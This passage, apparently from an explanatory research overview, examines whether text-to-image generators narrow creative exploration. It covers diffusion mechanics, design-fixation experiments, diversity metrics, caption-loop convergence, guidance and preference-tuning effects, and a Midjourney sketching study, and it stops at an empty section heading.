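# Do image generators make creative work more alike, and how do designers and teachers keep exploration open?

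## How image generators work, and what fixation and homogenisation mean

A text-to-image model produces pictures from a written description, called a prompt. DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion made the technique widely known in 2022, and designers, illustrators and students now use their successors to look for inspiration, try out concepts and alter finished images. Researchers worry about two possible effects. A designer may stick to whatever the tool shows early on and explore fewer alternatives, which is a case of design fixation. Designers as a group may also produce similar work because so many of them use the same few models, which is called homogenisation. Either can happen without the other, and researchers measure them in different ways.

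### From noise to picture

Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *i1*, describe most leading image generators as diffusion models. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains diffusion as two opposite processes, one that turns a picture into random noise and one that recovers a picture from noise. Engineers add noise to millions of training pictures so that a neural network can learn to reverse the process.

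The arithmetic is short. In the version that *Paint-Anything* (2026) sets out, a number t runs from 0 (clean picture) to 1 (pure noise), and

noisy picture = (1 − t) × picture + t × noise.

The network receives the noisy picture, the value of t and the text, and has to predict the noise minus the picture. For example, if a point has brightness 0.8 and a noise value of −0.4, the mixture halfway, at t = 0.5, is 0.2, and the correct prediction is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. Moving back from t = 0.5 to 0 means subtracting half of −1.2 from 0.2, which gives 0.8 again.

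A new picture has no original to recover, so the program starts from pure noise and the network makes a prediction from that. Many pictures could lie behind the same noise, so the prediction is an average. According to *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), each step moves towards the average of the clean images that fit both the current noisy image and the prompt. Near the start, almost any picture of the right subject fits, so the average is a blur. After a small step towards it, fewer pictures fit and the next average is sharper. After enough steps, one picture remains. Zeng and colleagues used 250 steps in their test runs.

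The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes the three main parts of a current model. A language model that also handles images turns the prompt into numbers. A compressor shrinks pictures to a sixteenth of their width and height, so the heavy computation runs on a small grid, and then expands the result to full size. The third part is a network that removes the noise, using the numbers from the prompt at every step. Many systems strengthen the effect of the prompt by predicting twice, once with the text and once without it, and multiplying the difference (by 12, in the test runs for *i1*). Strong guidance of this kind fits the picture more closely to the words but also makes the results for one prompt more alike. It is one of several reasons why models favour typical images.

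A tool can offer four pictures that fit one prompt, or add another at one click, because each picture starts from different noise. In the procedure above, only this starting noise is random, so the same noise, prompt and settings produce the same picture. Some tools also make variants of a finished picture by adding a moderate amount of noise to it and then removing that noise. This preserves the broad layout, so the variant tends to look much like the original.

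The software fills in whatever the prompt leaves open. Zeng and colleagues found that training on long captions produced stronger models that did worse on short prompts, and that having a language model rewrite the prompt first reduced the problem. If a system rewrites prompts this way, a user may type six words and get an image based on sixty, most of them chosen by software.

Inpainting means regenerating a marked part of an image while the rest stays fixed. For example, the user paints a mask over the hat in a portrait and types "straw hat". In one common method, the program fills the masked area with noise and runs the usual denoising steps. After each step, it replaces everything outside the mask with the original picture, adding the amount of noise that matches that step. Each prediction is therefore based partly on the surroundings, so the new hat takes on the light and angle of the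 face. Other systems use a network trained for inpainting, with the mask as an extra input.

Newer models often edit without a mask. In *Paint-Anything*, the network receives the clean source image alongside the noise and the written instruction, and otherwise works as it does when generating a picture from scratch. The Qwen Team likewise uses a single model for generating and editing. Editing without a mask is convenient, but it makes changes harder to control, because the model redraws the whole picture and only its training preserves the parts the user didn't ask to change.

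### Jansson and Smith's experiments

Psychologists studied fixation long before image generators existed. In the 1930s and 1940s, they showed that people who know an object's usual function struggle to see another use for it, and that people who have solved several problems with one method keep using it even when a shorter one is available. In 1991, David Jansson and Steven Smith applied the idea to design, defining design fixation as "blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts" that limits what a designer comes up with.

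Crilly and Cardoso (2017), in *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?*, summarise the experiments on fixation. Student designers, working alone, had to think up a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people or a spill-proof disposable coffee cup. One group received the written brief and a picture of an existing solution, while the control group received only the brief. The two groups produced about the same number of designs, but the group that had seen the picture included features of the pictured example more often. Perttula and Liikkanen (2006), in *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation*, report that the effect also appeared among experienced designers.

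Likeness to an example is weak evidence of fixation by itself, since a sensible designer borrows what works. Jansson and Smith therefore built faults into their examples. The measuring cup was supposed to measure any amount, but the example could measure only in fixed increments. The coffee-cup brief, as reconstructed in the catalogue entry *Disposable Spill-Proof Coffee Cup*, ruled out straws and mouthpieces. When Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013) reused the task in *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, they counted both features among the signs of fixation. Nobody has a good reason to copy a fault that the brief forbids, yet people did so even after instructions to avoid the faults, which is the best evidence that the copying was unintended.

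It is less certain how general the effect is. Purcell, Williams and colleagues (1993), in *Fixation Effects*, found it again with designers from the original discipline and the original example, but not with designers from other disciplines or with a different example. A later study by Purcell and Gero, reviewed in the Delft thesis chapter *Using precedents in a design task*, found fixation in mechanical engineers but not in industrial designers. Purcell and Gero attributed this to training that rewards being different. According to the chapter, they scored only technical principles and functional details. They left out form and meaning, which matter a great deal to industrial designers and are mostly what a picture conveys, so the scoring could have missed designers who copied the example's look but not its mechanism.

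Researchers also disagree about the cause. Perttula and Liikkanen contrast unconscious copying with a simpler explanation, that examples use up the obvious ideas. People tend to think of the most common solutions first. If the experimenter has already shown those solutions, participants can't count them as their own ideas, so their range shrinks without any mental block. In an earlier experiment by Perttula and Liikkanen, people who saw examples at the start covered fewer categories of idea than people who saw them after twenty minutes. A narrower range after seeing pictures therefore does not establish fixation in Jansson and Smith's sense, though copied faults are stronger evidence of it.

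Fixation does not always make designs worse. Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015) pooled 43 design studies in *Fixation or inspiration?* and found that people who saw examples produced fewer categories of idea, but more novel ideas. Solutions that copied more from the examples also tended to be of higher quality. The benefits were larger when experimenters showed fewer and less common examples, and Sio and colleagues suggest that a single unusual example leads people to explore one remote part of the problem more deeply. In ordinary use, an image generator instead supplies a stream of images that are mostly typical of their subject, so I would not assume these benefits carry over without a test.

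### Three forms of fixation

In *Design fixation*, Youmans and Arciszewski (2014) complained that the term had come to cover too much and proposed three classes of fixation.

- **Unconscious adherence.** The designer draws a lamp with a brass stem, believes the stem to be a new idea, and has forgotten the generated picture that contained it.
- **Conscious blocking.** The designer notices that every sketch is a variation on the same lamp and still does not get away from it.
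- **Intentional resistance.** The designer could pursue something else and decides against it, perhaps because the client liked the lamp or the firm knows how to make it.

Authors define these categories differently. Howard and colleagues describe conscious blocking as an inability to break free, whereas *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes it as setting aside alternatives that the designer knows exist. Howard and colleagues also add a category, unconscious blocking, for people who encounter the example during the task. Crilly and Cardoso's working definition limits fixation to restricted exploration that results from an unconscious bias, which excludes the deliberate cases. Under their definition, fixation need not do harm.

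The distinction matters for remedies because reminding someone that the brass stem came from a picture may help if they have forgotten, but will do nothing if they chose it on purpose. Counting copied features gives the same result in both cases, so researchers need interviews or a record of the work in progress to distinguish them.

### Four measures

Experiments on fixation commonly use four measures. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues used all four in a study where 60 people sketched avatars for a chatbot, and this section uses their numbers to show how the formulas work. The researchers chose 14 features of an example avatar beforehand. Two raters, who did not know which group each sketch came from, sorted all 277 sketches into 83 clusters of similar ideas.

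| Measure | How to calculate it | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Number of sketches a person makes in the time allowed | 5 sketches give 5 |
| Fixation score | Features repeated from the example ÷ features in the example | 7 of 14 features give 0.5 |
| Variety | (Clusters the person's sketches fall into − 1) ÷ (all clusters − 1) | 5 of 83 clusters give 4/82, about 0.05 |
| Originality | 1 − (other people with an idea in that cluster ÷ all other people) | An idea shared with 6 of 59 others gives 1 − 6/59, about 0.90 |

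A variety score of 0.05 is respectable, though it looks low. To score 1, a person would have to draw something in every cluster that the 60 participants produced together. Participants averaged between four and five sketches each, and someone who draws five different kinds of thing can score at most 4/82. Variety therefore depends heavily on fluency, and a tool that takes up drawing time can lower variety because people draw less. The score also depends on how finely the raters sort the sketches. If they put all animals in one cluster, a cat and an octopus count as one idea.

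Originality in this sense means rarity within the study. A sketch of an idea nobody else had scores 1 even if the idea is useless, and a fine drawing of a common idea scores low. Some studies use "originality" for a different measure, judges' ratings of how new a work seems.

The originality score also depends on who is in the comparison pool. If all 20 people in one of three equal groups draw the same kind of avatar and nobody in the other groups does, each of them shares the idea with 19 of 59 others and scores about 0.68 for originality. That is well above the middle of the scale, even though the group has converged completely.

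### Embedding distance

Researchers can sort 277 sketches by hand, but sorting a million uploads that way is impractical, so they use embedding distance for large collections. A model such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures paired with captions, turns each image into a list of several hundred numbers, called its embedding. Images with similar content get similar lists. To compare two images, researchers treat their lists as arrows and subtract the cosine of the angle between them from 1. For example, the two-number lists (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6, so their distance is 0.4. Identical lists have a distance of 0. The average distance over all pairs of works in a group measures how much the works differ. The same procedure works for texts.

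The method is quick and repeatable, but the result depends on which features the embedding model has learned to encode. A model trained with captions is highly sensitive to what captions mention, such as the subject and broad style. Two posters with the same composition and visual joke can therefore be far apart because one shows a dog and the other a teapot, while two dog portraits based on quite different ideas can be close together. Switching embedding models can also alter the size of a difference between groups, so distances from separate studies are not directly comparable.

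An average distance can also hide clusters. Suppose ten works fall into two batches of five, with identical works within each batch and a distance of 1 between the batches. Of the 45 pairs, 25 run between the batches, so the average distance is 25/45, or about 0.56. Ten works that all differ from one another by 0.5 have a lower average, even though they contain ten ideas rather than two. A steady average therefore doesn't prove that nothing has converged, and it's important to look at the clusters too.

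### One person's range and the group's

Variety describes how much one person's work differs from piece to piece, while collective diversity describes how much work differs between people. Homogenisation is a fall in collective diversity. Variety and collective diversity can move in opposite directions, as an invented example shows.

Suppose three designers each propose posters for a public library. Working alone, Ana draws open doors and stacked books, Ben draws reading animals and a lit window, and Chloe draws a street map and a tree. Each has two kinds of idea, and together they have six. Now suppose all three use an image generator. Each types something about a library at night, looks through the results, and ends up with the same three ideas: a glowing book, a tree growing out of pages and a reader on a moon. Each designer now has three kinds of idea instead of two, but the group as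 a whole has three instead of six.

Ana, Ben and Chloe would each be right to report that the tool widened their search. A researcher who counted the kinds of idea per designer would record a 50% increase, but would find the loss of variety across the group only by comparing the three sets of posters. A library that commissioned all three designers would be right to be disappointed by that loss.

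Quality is also distinct from originality. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) reports, from a review of research on online design contests, that average quality is higher but originality is much lower when entrants can see the leading entries. This trade-off can occur without image generators, because people who learn what works from good examples also pick up what those examples look like.

Evidence about image generators therefore has to answer three questions separately:

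1. Is each work better?
2. Does each person explore more?
3. Do different people's works differ?

Quality, individual range and collective diversity require different data. Judges can rate the quality of a single work. Measuring a person's range requires several of their ideas, including the discarded ones. Measuring collective diversity requires work by many people on the same or a comparable brief, with and without the image generator. An experiment in which everyone submits one finished picture can show whether the pictures improved and whether they became more alike, but not how widely each person searched before choosing one.

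## Image generators running without people

If designers who share an image generator produce similar work, the likeness may come partly from the model and partly from how people use it. Researchers can examine the model's part by letting models run with nobody choosing among the pictures. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) did this in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* by connecting an image generator to a program that describes images.

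### The caption loop

Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model from 2023, drew a picture from a written scene. LLaVA, a language model that also accepts images as input, described the picture in at most 50 words. That description became the next prompt, and the loop ran for 100 rounds.

Hintze and colleagues wanted starting scenes that were as unlike one another as possible. A language model wrote scenes from random words, and over 2,000 steps a search program replaced the least unusual scene whenever it found a more unusual one. The researchers then ran each of the 100 remaining scenes at seven settings of LLaVA's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, for a total of 700 runs.

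Little of the starting scenes survived. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy papers, moved on to people reading in a library and ended in a luxurious red room. The descriptions changed quickly at first, then less after about 20 rounds. A higher temperature made the change in each round larger (a cosine distance of about 0.22, compared with 0.13 at the lowest settings) but barely affected the final distance from the start (about 0.87, compared with 0.85).

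The final descriptions fell into 12 clusters, including lighthouses by the sea, Gothic cathedrals, palatial rooms and city streets at night. Hintze and colleagues call the result "visual elevator music".

The evidence for convergence is stronger than the evidence for exactly 12 groups. The sorting method divides any collection into as many groups as the researcher asks for, and Hintze and colleagues used a rule of thumb to decide when extra groups stopped helping. The same rule gave between 14 and 20 groups when applied to one temperature at a time. A whole collection can't contain fewer kinds of picture than one of its parts, so the rule must have produced coarser groups for the pooled runs. Some of the 12 are broad, such as one for landscapes and animals. The final pictures are better evidence, because the same bridge, lone tree and room with three tall windows recur among 100 runs from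 100 different scenes.

To check whether the result depended on the two models, Hintze and colleagues paired four image generators with four describers and ran each pair 40 times. Every pair again ended in clusters of similar images, with slightly different motifs. The choice of describer accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the text changed per round, and the choice of generator for only 0.2%. The loop therefore doesn't isolate the effect of image generators. Much of the convergence may come from the describer, which was instructed to use "vivid, artistic terms" that suit dramatic scenes, such as a stormy lighthouse, better than ordinary ones, such as a bus stop.

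Two further checks were inconclusive. Hintze and colleagues tried longer descriptions with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which accepts longer prompts, but found that embedding distances between long texts are not comparable with those between short ones, so fuller descriptions might still slow or stop the drift. They also extended some runs to 1,000 rounds, which they examined only informally. The picture reached after 100 rounds mostly kept coming back, but the runs occasionally jumped from one motif to another, so some motifs may be temporary.

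A bias too small to notice in a single picture can determine where a long loop ends, because each description drops details and each new picture fills the gaps with something likely. Suppose an unusual detail has a 90% chance of surviving each round. It then has a 12% chance of lasting 20 rounds and about a 1 in 38,000 chance of lasting 100. Frederic Bartlett showed in 1932 that a story passed along a chain of people similarly drifts towards what the tellers already find familiar.

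Other loops have behaved in roughly the same way. In *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), runs fell into repeating cycles and kept some original subjects better than others. Toilets and fire hydrants appeared in fewer than 40% of pictures from the tenth round on, while people, trains, apples and elephants appeared more often. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) reports that consecutive pictures were usually very similar from the second round. This shows that single runs settled down, which is a weaker finding than separate runs arriving at the same place.

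Nobody chose, edited or rejected a picture in any of these experiments. A designer who keeps getting lighthouses can stop the drift by typing a different prompt. The loops show what these models produce without human intervention, but they don't measure how alike people's work becomes.

### Frequent subjects in the training data

The bias starts with the pictures that developers collect. *LongCat-Next* (2026), which describes a model that handles both text and images, reports that a large fraction of web image data concentrates on common patterns such as generic portraits and everyday objects. The model's developers rebalanced their own set of about 300 million captioned images for this reason.

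Models also draw common things better. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that in four models, frequent concepts came out closer to their real counterparts than rare ones did. In *Imbalance in Balance* (2025), models combined two concepts in one picture more successfully when the concepts occurred more often in the training data. A user who asks for something rare is therefore more likely to get a poor picture and go back to something common.

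The evidence is thinner for the newest models, because most developers don't publish their training data. *CuRe* (2025) counted cultural artefacts in the data behind Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older model whose data are open, and found a few very common items and many rare ones. Users' ratings of the model's pictures tended to follow these counts, though only weakly for art and architecture. Ratings for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev followed the same counts in a similar way, which suggests but doesn't prove that their training data are similarly uneven.

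A model does not stop producing unusual pictures just because they are rare in its training data. If 90% of the lighthouse pictures in the training data show a storm, a model that copied those proportions would still draw 10% of its lighthouses without one. A user who looks at four results would see only storms about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), but would find a lighthouse without a storm by asking for more.

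Unclear prompts can narrow the results much further. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) documents nearly identical pictures that recur when a generator receives unrelated prompts it does not recognise. One shows a woman with a bird in place of a hat. Adding style words changed the surface appearance of such pictures but not the motif. Newer models can also produce stock symbols for abstract ideas. In *ACVA-Bench* (2026), GPT-Image-2 repeatedly used wedding rings and hearts for "marriage" and open arms or released birds for "freedom". But there were only three pictures per idea, and other models depicted the ideas differently.

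### Guidance

Guidance multiplies the difference between the predictions with and without the text. With w as the guidance weight, the formula is:

guided prediction = prediction without text + w × (prediction with text − prediction without text).

At w = 1 the result is simply the prediction with text. A higher w exaggerates whatever the text adds. Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026), in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, set out what this aims at in terms of probability:

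guided chance of a picture ∝ ordinary chance given the prompt × (chance that the prompt fits the picture)^(w − 1).

The last factor is larger for pictures that match the prompt unmistakably, and raising it to a power increases their advantage. In an invented example, the prompt "a lighthouse" has two possible results. Without extra guidance, 60% of pictures show a tower against a storm and 40% show a small lighthouse behind washing lines. Both are correct, but the model's estimate of how likely the prompt is to fit is 1.5 times as high for the storm picture. The odds of a storm are then 1.5 × 1.5^(w − 1), or 1.5^w.

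| Guidance weight | Odds of a storm | Storm | Washing lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% | 23% |
| 7.5 | 20.9 to 1 | 95% | 5% |

Although the prompt doesn't rule out washing lines, the chance that a set of four pictures includes any falls from 87% at w = 1 to 17% at w = 7.5, the weight Hintze and colleagues used in their main runs.

Metzer and colleagues show that real generators only approximate this formula. They also prove that the trade-off is unavoidable in the ideal case. On a logarithmic scale, the range lost to guidance equals the gain in fit plus the distance the results have moved from the model's ordinary output for that prompt. Their equations imply that at weight w, raising fit by one more unit lowers range by w units, so each further unit of fit reduces range more than the one before.

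Metzer and colleagues also tested FLUX.2, a recent model family. At w = 1, pictures from the same prompt differed widely in layout, light, pose and style. At w = 6.25, a recommended weight for the version they used, every picture of a corgi in space showed the same pose on a bicycle in front of a galaxy. Pictures of houses still varied in building and framing at w = 13. A designer using the same setting for different prompts may therefore get varied pictures from some and nearly identical ones from others.

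In *Breaking the Lock-in*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2026) lowered the weight to 2 in three slightly older models. They measured recall, roughly the share of real photographs that resemble at least one generated picture. For prompts naming everyday objects and animals, recall rose from 0.26 to 0.51 in Stable Diffusion 3.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 in FLUX.1-dev and from 0.16 to 0.28 in SANA1.5. The pictures matched their prompts slightly less well.

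Measures of diversity don't always agree. The Vendi score estimates how many clearly different pictures a set contains. When Kwon and colleagues switched to ordinary photo captions, lowering the weight in Stable Diffusion 3.5 raised recall from 0.25 to 0.43 but cut the Vendi score from 2.29 to 1.83. One measure may count distortions at high weights as differences while the other does not. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) found that both measures fell in Stable Diffusion 1.4, a much older model, as the weight rose from 3.5 to 7.5.

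Parts of the drawing process other than guidance also narrow results. Kwon and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 3 from 100 different noise patterns per prompt and found that the network's average internal signal was almost the same each time during the first steps, when the layout forms. Different noise then has little chance of producing a different layout. Weakening that shared signal early on raised recall in Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 0.26 to 0.65 but somewhat reduced picture quality.

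Developers also train faster versions that need only a few steps, and this too can reduce diversity. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) describes a small correction to the first step that raised diversity by 37% in a four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

### Tuning on human preferences

After the main training, developers often adjust an image generator to produce pictures that people like. People compare pictures, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the generator to earn high predicted ratings. The average rating is highest when every picture is of the best-rated kind, so this goal alone doesn't reward variety. If the second model rates glossy pictures too highly, the generator learns to make every picture glossy.

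In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect by tuning FLUX.1-dev in several ways. They wrote 3,200 prompts that asked for particular faces, styles, layouts and lighting. Before tuning, the model scored 0.179 for coverage of artistic styles. Flow-GRPO, a common tuning method, cut this to 0.044 while raising the predicted human rating from 0.310 to 0.367. Another method, DanceGRPO, lowered it to 0.130. Because the prompts named specific styles, the drop shows that the tuned model had become worse at producing styles other than its default when asked, which is more serious than a change in the default itself.

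The loss isn't inevitable. With the same rating model, another existing method raised style coverage to 0.234, and the researchers' own method raised it to 0.253. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) also describes a method that kept pictures more varied than standard preference training did, and the gap grew as training went on. These results come from researchers' own training runs and don't measure how much variety any commercial product has lost.

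### Fifteen models designing interfaces

Similar output also occurs outside image generation. In *Design Creativity Bench*, Rusia, Bhole and colleagues (2026) tested language models on interface design, where the model writes the code for a screen such as a dashboard or a settings page. They gave 15 current models 160 briefs each. The briefs came in pairs that shared a goal but differed in product and content. For example, one brief might involve a patient queue and the other a different business. Human designers worked from the same briefs, adapting examples from public design libraries.

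A program scored how much two screens differed in layout and colour, from 0 to 1. Its scores agreed fairly well with human judgments on 100 pairs.

| Measure | 15 models | Human designs |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria in the brief met | 93.4% to 99.2% | 98.0% |
| Difference from other models' designs for the same brief | 0.592 | 0.764 |
| Difference between two designs for paired briefs | 0.581 | 0.902 |

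The models followed the briefs, but their designs resembled one another more than they resembled human designs. Every model scored below the human figure on both measures of difference. GPT-6 Astra differed most from its competitors (0.646) but changed its own design least between paired briefs (0.472), using the same distinctive style for nearly all of them.

The 0.764 figure compares human designs with the models' designs, so it doesn't measure how much human designers differ from each other. The 0.902 figure may compare two designers who started from different library examples, whereas each model was compared with itself. Some of the gap between humans and models probably comes from the change of designer, because two human screens for paired briefs differed more than one model's screens for unrelated tasks, which averaged 0.811. Rusia and colleagues, who work for a company that makes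 AI design tools, used default settings and never asked the models for variety. Nobody revised the results, though a working designer would.

### Can a model be fixated?

In *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that generative models themselves show design fixation. They define it as a state in which a model explores only part of what it could generate because of an "unconscious bias". They attribute this bias to two technical causes, unbalanced data and the limits of the model's architecture, and to human causes, including badly written prompts.

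The evidence comes from ten novice designers who used ChatGPT and Midjourney to design office chairs. Of the 96 chairs they submitted, only two were shown from the front, and most were shown at a 45-degree angle. Prompts involving feathers, LED lights and a spider's web produced similar colours. One participant asked for a chair with a neck brace and didn't get one. Eight of the ten noticed repetition in Midjourney's pictures.

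Chen, Song and colleagues then compared the chairs with 105 entries from the Red Dot design contest. The average embedding distance was 16.05 among the generated chairs and 16.25 among the contest entries, a gap of about 1%. The gap was about 15% for shape and 17% for colour. But ten people made all the generated chairs, about ten each, while the contest rewards entries that stand out. The participants also chose which chairs to submit, so their choices account for part of the likeness. The significance test used distances between pairs of chairs, although each generated chair appears in 95 pairs, which makes the small overall gap look more certain than it is.

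Like people fixated on an example, image generators produce a narrow range of familiar solutions when others are possible, but the analogy doesn't extend to the cause. Jansson and Smith could attribute copying to the example because their control group never saw it. There is no equivalent control for a model's training pictures, since the model can't draw without them. A closer equivalent would be to run one model with and without a faulty reference picture and count the copied faults.

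People also become fixated on something they have seen, whereas a generator that starts from fresh noise has no record of its last picture. Its fourth picture of a lighthouse resembles the first because both come from the same set of probabilities. This is closer to the tendency Perttula and Liikkanen describe, in which people think of the most common solutions first, even without seeing an example.

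The missing front views may be only a default, which a few words in the prompt could change. The missing neck brace looks more like a limit on what the model can draw, so rewording the prompt may not help. Lowering the guidance weight can immediately widen the range of images a model produces, whereas warnings did not stop Jansson and Smith's participants from copying.

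## The chatbot avatar experiment

Unlike the caption loops, which involved no people, a May 2023 experiment by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues tested how an image generator affects the person using it. Participants in Melbourne sketched with access to Midjourney V4. That model is now more than three years old, but writers still cite the experiment as evidence about today's tools. Harvard Design Magazine's *Fixation by Design*, which discusses a course taught in spring 2026, cites it in criticizing how designers now use these tools.

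### Three groups and a planted robot

The researchers gave all 60 participants the same written brief, which was to design a character to represent a chatbot that is "kind, loving, caring, and intelligent" and to make as many sketches as possible in 20 minutes. The brief included a drawing of a cute robot below the text, labelled as an example for reference only. The researchers had drawn the robot themselves and given it the 14 features counted in the fixation score. They also asked participants aloud to produce as many different ideas as they could.

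The 60 participants were randomly assigned to three groups of 20. The first group had only pens, pencils and paper. The second could also search Google Images on a laptop, and the third could type prompts into Midjourney, which returned four pictures each time. Everyone drew by hand, so the tools supplied inspiration rather than finished work.

The participants were 26 years old on average and studied subjects from art and design to business and engineering. All had some experience of visual design, but few had worked in the industry. In a questionnaire after the task, the groups did not clearly differ in how demanding they found the work.

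### Estimates for the two tools

The table compares each tool with drawing unaided. The brackets show 89% intervals, which each have an 89% chance of containing the true value if the statistical model is right.

| Measure | Google Images | Midjourney V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation | +0.27 (0.05 to 0.48) | +0.32 (0.11 to 0.54) |
| Fluency | −0.49 (−0.88 to −0.10) | −0.21 (−0.66 to 0.26) |
| Variety | −0.39 (−0.84 to −0.06) | −0.29 (−0.74 to 0.17) |
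| Originality | −0.01 (−0.04 to 0.01) | −0.03 (−0.06 to −0.01) |

The table's upper limit of −0.06 for Google Images on variety is probably a misprint for +0.06, which fits the reported standard deviation of 0.28. The effect of search on variety is therefore less certain than it looks.

The rows use different scales, so their sizes are hard to compare. Converted into ordinary units, the estimates come to roughly the following.

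| Measure | No tool | Google Images | Midjourney V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example's features in a typical sketch (of 14) | 3.3 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Sketches per person | 5.6 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Kinds of idea per person | 3.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Originality score (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The clearest result was that both tools raised fixation. People using Midjourney repeated about 1.5 more of the robot's features per sketch than people without a tool. The chance that the tool raised the fixation score at all was above 99% for Midjourney and 98% for Google Images.

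Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues also conclude that Midjourney caused more fixation than image search, but the evidence for this is weak. The two estimates differ by a quarter of a feature, and their intervals overlap almost completely. The researchers tested each tool against the group that had no tool, but they didn't test the two tools against each other.

In the study's estimates, people using image search had lower fluency and variety than people using Midjourney. In their closing summary, the researchers reverse this and write that the image generator group was lower on both. *Inkspire* (2025), which presents a sketching tool for designers, repeats the reversed comparison.

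Much of the loss in fluency came from time spent at the laptop. When the researchers adjusted for the time each person spent sketching, Midjourney's effect on fluency changed from −0.21 to +0.10, with an interval from −0.39 to 0.58. The drop in the number of sketches explains much of the loss in variety. Among people with the same number of sketches, search had almost no effect on variety (+0.02), and Midjourney's effect was −0.15, with an interval from −0.53 to 0.23.

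Originality fell by only 0.03, which means that fewer than two more of the 59 other participants had an idea of the same kind. The researchers put the probability that the effect was negative at 97%, but they call its size negligible. Because the score pools all three groups, it can't show whether Midjourney users' ideas became more alike.

### From the brief to the sketch

To find out how the robot's features got into the drawings, Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues followed the Midjourney group's work from the brief to the prompts, images, and sketches.

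The 20 people typed 117 prompts, about six each. The prompts averaged 3.5 words, and 52 of them (44%) reused at least one word from the brief. "Kind" appeared 27 times, "chatbot" 24 times and "intelligent" 20 times. Some participants said they borrowed words because they felt stuck. Others wanted to be sure of meeting the brief, which is sensible when judging a finished design but narrows a search for ideas from the start.

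The most common word was "robot", which appeared 38 times but wasn't in the brief. Participants may have taken it from the example, though many people would probably think of a robot when asked to draw a chatbot. In all, 78 prompts contained a word from the brief or a term for a robot, and 39 contained neither.

Midjourney returned 468 pictures for these prompts, and 206 of them (also 44%) showed humanoid robots similar to the example. Changing an adjective made little difference. One participant typed "Chatbot", "A caring chatbot", "A kind chatbot" twice, and "An intelligent chatbot". The pictures had much the same theme each time, and the participant drew a single robot.

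Another participant started with "Intelligent robot" and noticed that the results looked clever but not kind. He then tried "Caring robot" and "Baymax", an inflatable robot in a Disney film. The fault he noticed was real, but he tried only other robots and never asked whether the character had to be one.

Finally, the researchers compared the images with the sketches that followed. The group made 92 sketches, ten of them before typing any prompt. For the other 82, the researchers counted how many of the example robot's features appeared in the sketch and in the latest set of images its maker had seen. The correlation between the two counts was 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that sketches and images rank in exactly the same order. People who had just seen images with more of the robot's features tended to draw more of them. One participant said, "I would just kind of copy it and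 then tweak it".

The correlation doesn't show how much of the likeness the pictures caused. Someone already thinking of a robot is likely to type "robot", see robots and draw one, but might have drawn the same thing without seeing the pictures. The 82 sketches came from only 20 people, so they aren't independent. An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing some participants pictures made from another person's prompts. If their sketches still resembled the pictures, the pictures would be the likely cause.

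### Fixation displacement

Some participants moved away from the example robot but became fixated on the images the AI supplied, which Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call fixation displacement. One participant began with the prompt "Goddess" and went on to "Goddess of knowledge", "Goddess of love" and "Loving face". The first sketch was a woman's face. The next ones were much the same, and all closely resembled the images on the screen.

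The fixation score can't detect copying from other pictures, because it counts only features of the original robot. The woman's face shared a few of these, such as eyes, a mouth and ears. If those three were the only matches, the sketch would score 3/14, or 0.21. People who worked without any tool typically scored slightly higher, about 0.24, so a participant who repeatedly copied such pictures would count as less fixated than average.

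The other measures don't solve the problem. A low variety score would show that the faces were all of one kind, but not that the idea came from Midjourney. A copied idea could also score high on originality, since a goddess is rare among 60 people who have just looked at a robot. Detecting displacement requires comparing each sketch with the pictures its maker saw. The researchers did this by eye and described individual cases, but didn't count how many people were affected. They didn't do the same for the Google Images group, so displacement onto photographs and drawings found by search may be just as common.

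Whether the goddess sketches show a failure is also debatable. The participant had moved away from the example, and a kind goddess may suit the brief well. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome looks desirable if fixation means similarity to the example, but questionable if it means blind adherence to an idea. The sketches alone can't show whether the adherence was blind, because a designer could also have compared several directions and deliberately chosen the goddess.

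The researchers contrast this case with a participant who started with "Dragon" and continued with "Mother love", "Nurture" and "Intelligent". The last word led to "Einstein bot", "Cute einstein" and a drawing of an Einstein-like robot. The participant then dropped that idea, typed "Singularity" and "Consciousness", and finished with an abstract design unlike the example. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues regard this as closer to effective ideation with AI, though they still see some displacement in it.

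Both participants used the same model and began with prompts that had nothing to do with robots. After seeing the first pictures, one refined a single subject, while the other kept changing it. The variety score counts only sketches, so the dragon and the two prompts about care added nothing to it. Someone who tries a wide range of prompts but draws little can score worse than someone who draws five slightly different robots. No judge rated the quality of the designs either, so the preference for the second participant's route is based on how that route looks, without evidence that it produced a better result.

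### Weaknesses of the design

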